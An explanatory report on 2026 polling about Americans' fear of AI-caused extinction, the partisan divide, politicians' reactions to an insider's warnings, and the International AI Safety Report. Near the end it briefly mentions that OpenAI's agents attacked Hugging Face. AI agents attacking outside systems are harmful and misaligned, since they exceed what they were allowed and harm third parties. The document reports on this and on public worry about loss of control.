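The share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on the question. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon resigned. The lowest comes from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a figure in between, from a poll for Yahoo News. A YouGov survey asked about technology in general.

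| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, 1,770 adults | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, adults | March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | May to June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
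| Quinnipiac, 1,202 adults | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Differences between the questions explain much of why fear appears to halve by June and then nearly triple in these polls. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can honestly be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, but shouldn't call extinction likely. Only 38% told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned.

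Poll results are more consistent on how much this fear matters to people. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, about 93% did not name AI (25% of all voters). Some may think extinction is far off or that nothing can prevent it. Others may have answered without much thought, as some AI researchers probably do when surveys ask them for probabilities.

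When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The warnings in September were largely about autonomous agents, so this result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that talk of catastrophe doesn't erase other worries.

Americans also tend to be negative about AI in general. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for Our World in Data and found more negative than positive views in all of them, though the size of the gap varied with the wording. In the Pew Research Center's survey, which offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

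The public broadly supports caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults think AI is developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The figures come from a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC. About 8 in 10 wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could have taken "human control" to mean preventing a takeover or having a person check a machine's decision about a loan.

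### Before and after September 2026

Public opinion had turned against AI well before Coxon's post. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows one large jump in concern, between 2022 and 2023. Quinnipiac's figures rose later, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), as did figures from a Bentley University and Gallup survey that Semafor reported.

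| Pollster and answer | Results in order |
| --- | --- |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Bentley-Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025), nearly 40% (2026, before September) |

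The jump in Pew's figures came in the months when ChatGPT became popular and Hinton left Google, so the figures can't be used to separate the effect of the product from the effect of the warnings. The result barely changed over the next three years, despite further warnings.

The most useful comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked the same question before and after the September warnings. The share expecting more harm than good fell by two points, within the margin of error of about four points for comparing two polls of this size. But the question is about daily life, and someone who has become afraid of extinction may still find a chatbot helpful. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for its question about human survival.

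The share who think AI is moving too fast shows no jump in September either. It was 63% in a Pew survey in February, 71% in a YouGov (2026) poll in May and 64% in AP-NORC's poll in late September. The pollsters offered different answer choices, so there could have been a small change in either direction.

Other YouGov polls do point to a rise in concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports one in the United States, based on a poll taken on 18–21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after the same warnings, though 41% of the British public had already told King's College London in April that they were afraid of AI. The September warnings may well have made people more afraid of catastrophe for a while without changing their overall view of AI. Asking the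 same survival question every few months would show whether that fear lasts.

Concern about extinction is also becoming partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups could hear much the same experts, but liberals may have been more persuaded by the warnings, or they may have come to distrust an industry that a Republican president supports.

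### What politicians did with the warnings

Politicians responded to Coxon within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" (Axios). A week later, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026).

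Cruz's remark is more surprising because in 2025 he championed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a bill by 99 votes to 1. But calling a risk scary doesn't commit him to supporting any policy. Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development, so the warning gave him a larger audience but didn't change his position.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. On 30 November, Amodei was still asking for legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself. President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Three months is a short time for any legislature, so the lack of a law is weak evidence that the warnings failed. The US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic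 models, one of its toughest steps, before Coxon said anything.

Opposition to data centres has had more visible results. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new centres. Voters who worry about their electricity bills know what they want and whom to blame, while those who fear extinction mostly rank other issues higher. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. A politician therefore has less to gain from acting on extinction than one might expect from the 73% figure.

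### A panel instead of a famous name

Governments can also get expert opinion from the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and works with specialist writers and senior advisers, and a panel nominated by governments and international bodies comments on drafts. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, published in February. The writers have the final say over the text, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line.

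The International AI Safety Report's main advantage over a television interview is its range of contributors. Hinton and Russell advised on the first full edition in January 2025, but so did Narayanan and Dietterich, and Kapoor was one of the writers. People who disagree this much can still agree on how to describe the evidence and where they differ. The 2026 edition said that existing systems could not cause a loss of control (Axios), which is more reassuring than what most officials will have heard in September.

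The review describes disagreement in words, stating that opinion on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly". This wording avoids the false precision that Narayanan and Kapoor object to, but a minister can't tell from it whether experts are evenly split or whether nine in ten think the danger is remote. Printing the full spread of answers from a good survey next to the text would help.

Bengio is among the most prominent people who warn of catastrophe, so sceptics can reasonably ask how much he influences what the review emphasises. The review has sceptics among its own authors, which is a partial safeguard against this. It also covers only general-purpose AI, which leaves out many of the face-recognition and welfare-fraud detection systems that critics of extinction talk want governments to deal with. Because it makes no policy recommendations, governments can praise it without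 acting.

The International AI Safety Report is also slow. The 2026 edition came out five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An official who relied on it in September would have had a careful account of older systems, while Coxon and Hubinger were talking about what they had seen that year. Bengio's team published two short updates in late 2025, so it can publish more than once a year. Governments could ask the team to assess an insider's specific claims within a few weeks, before deciding whether to act on them.
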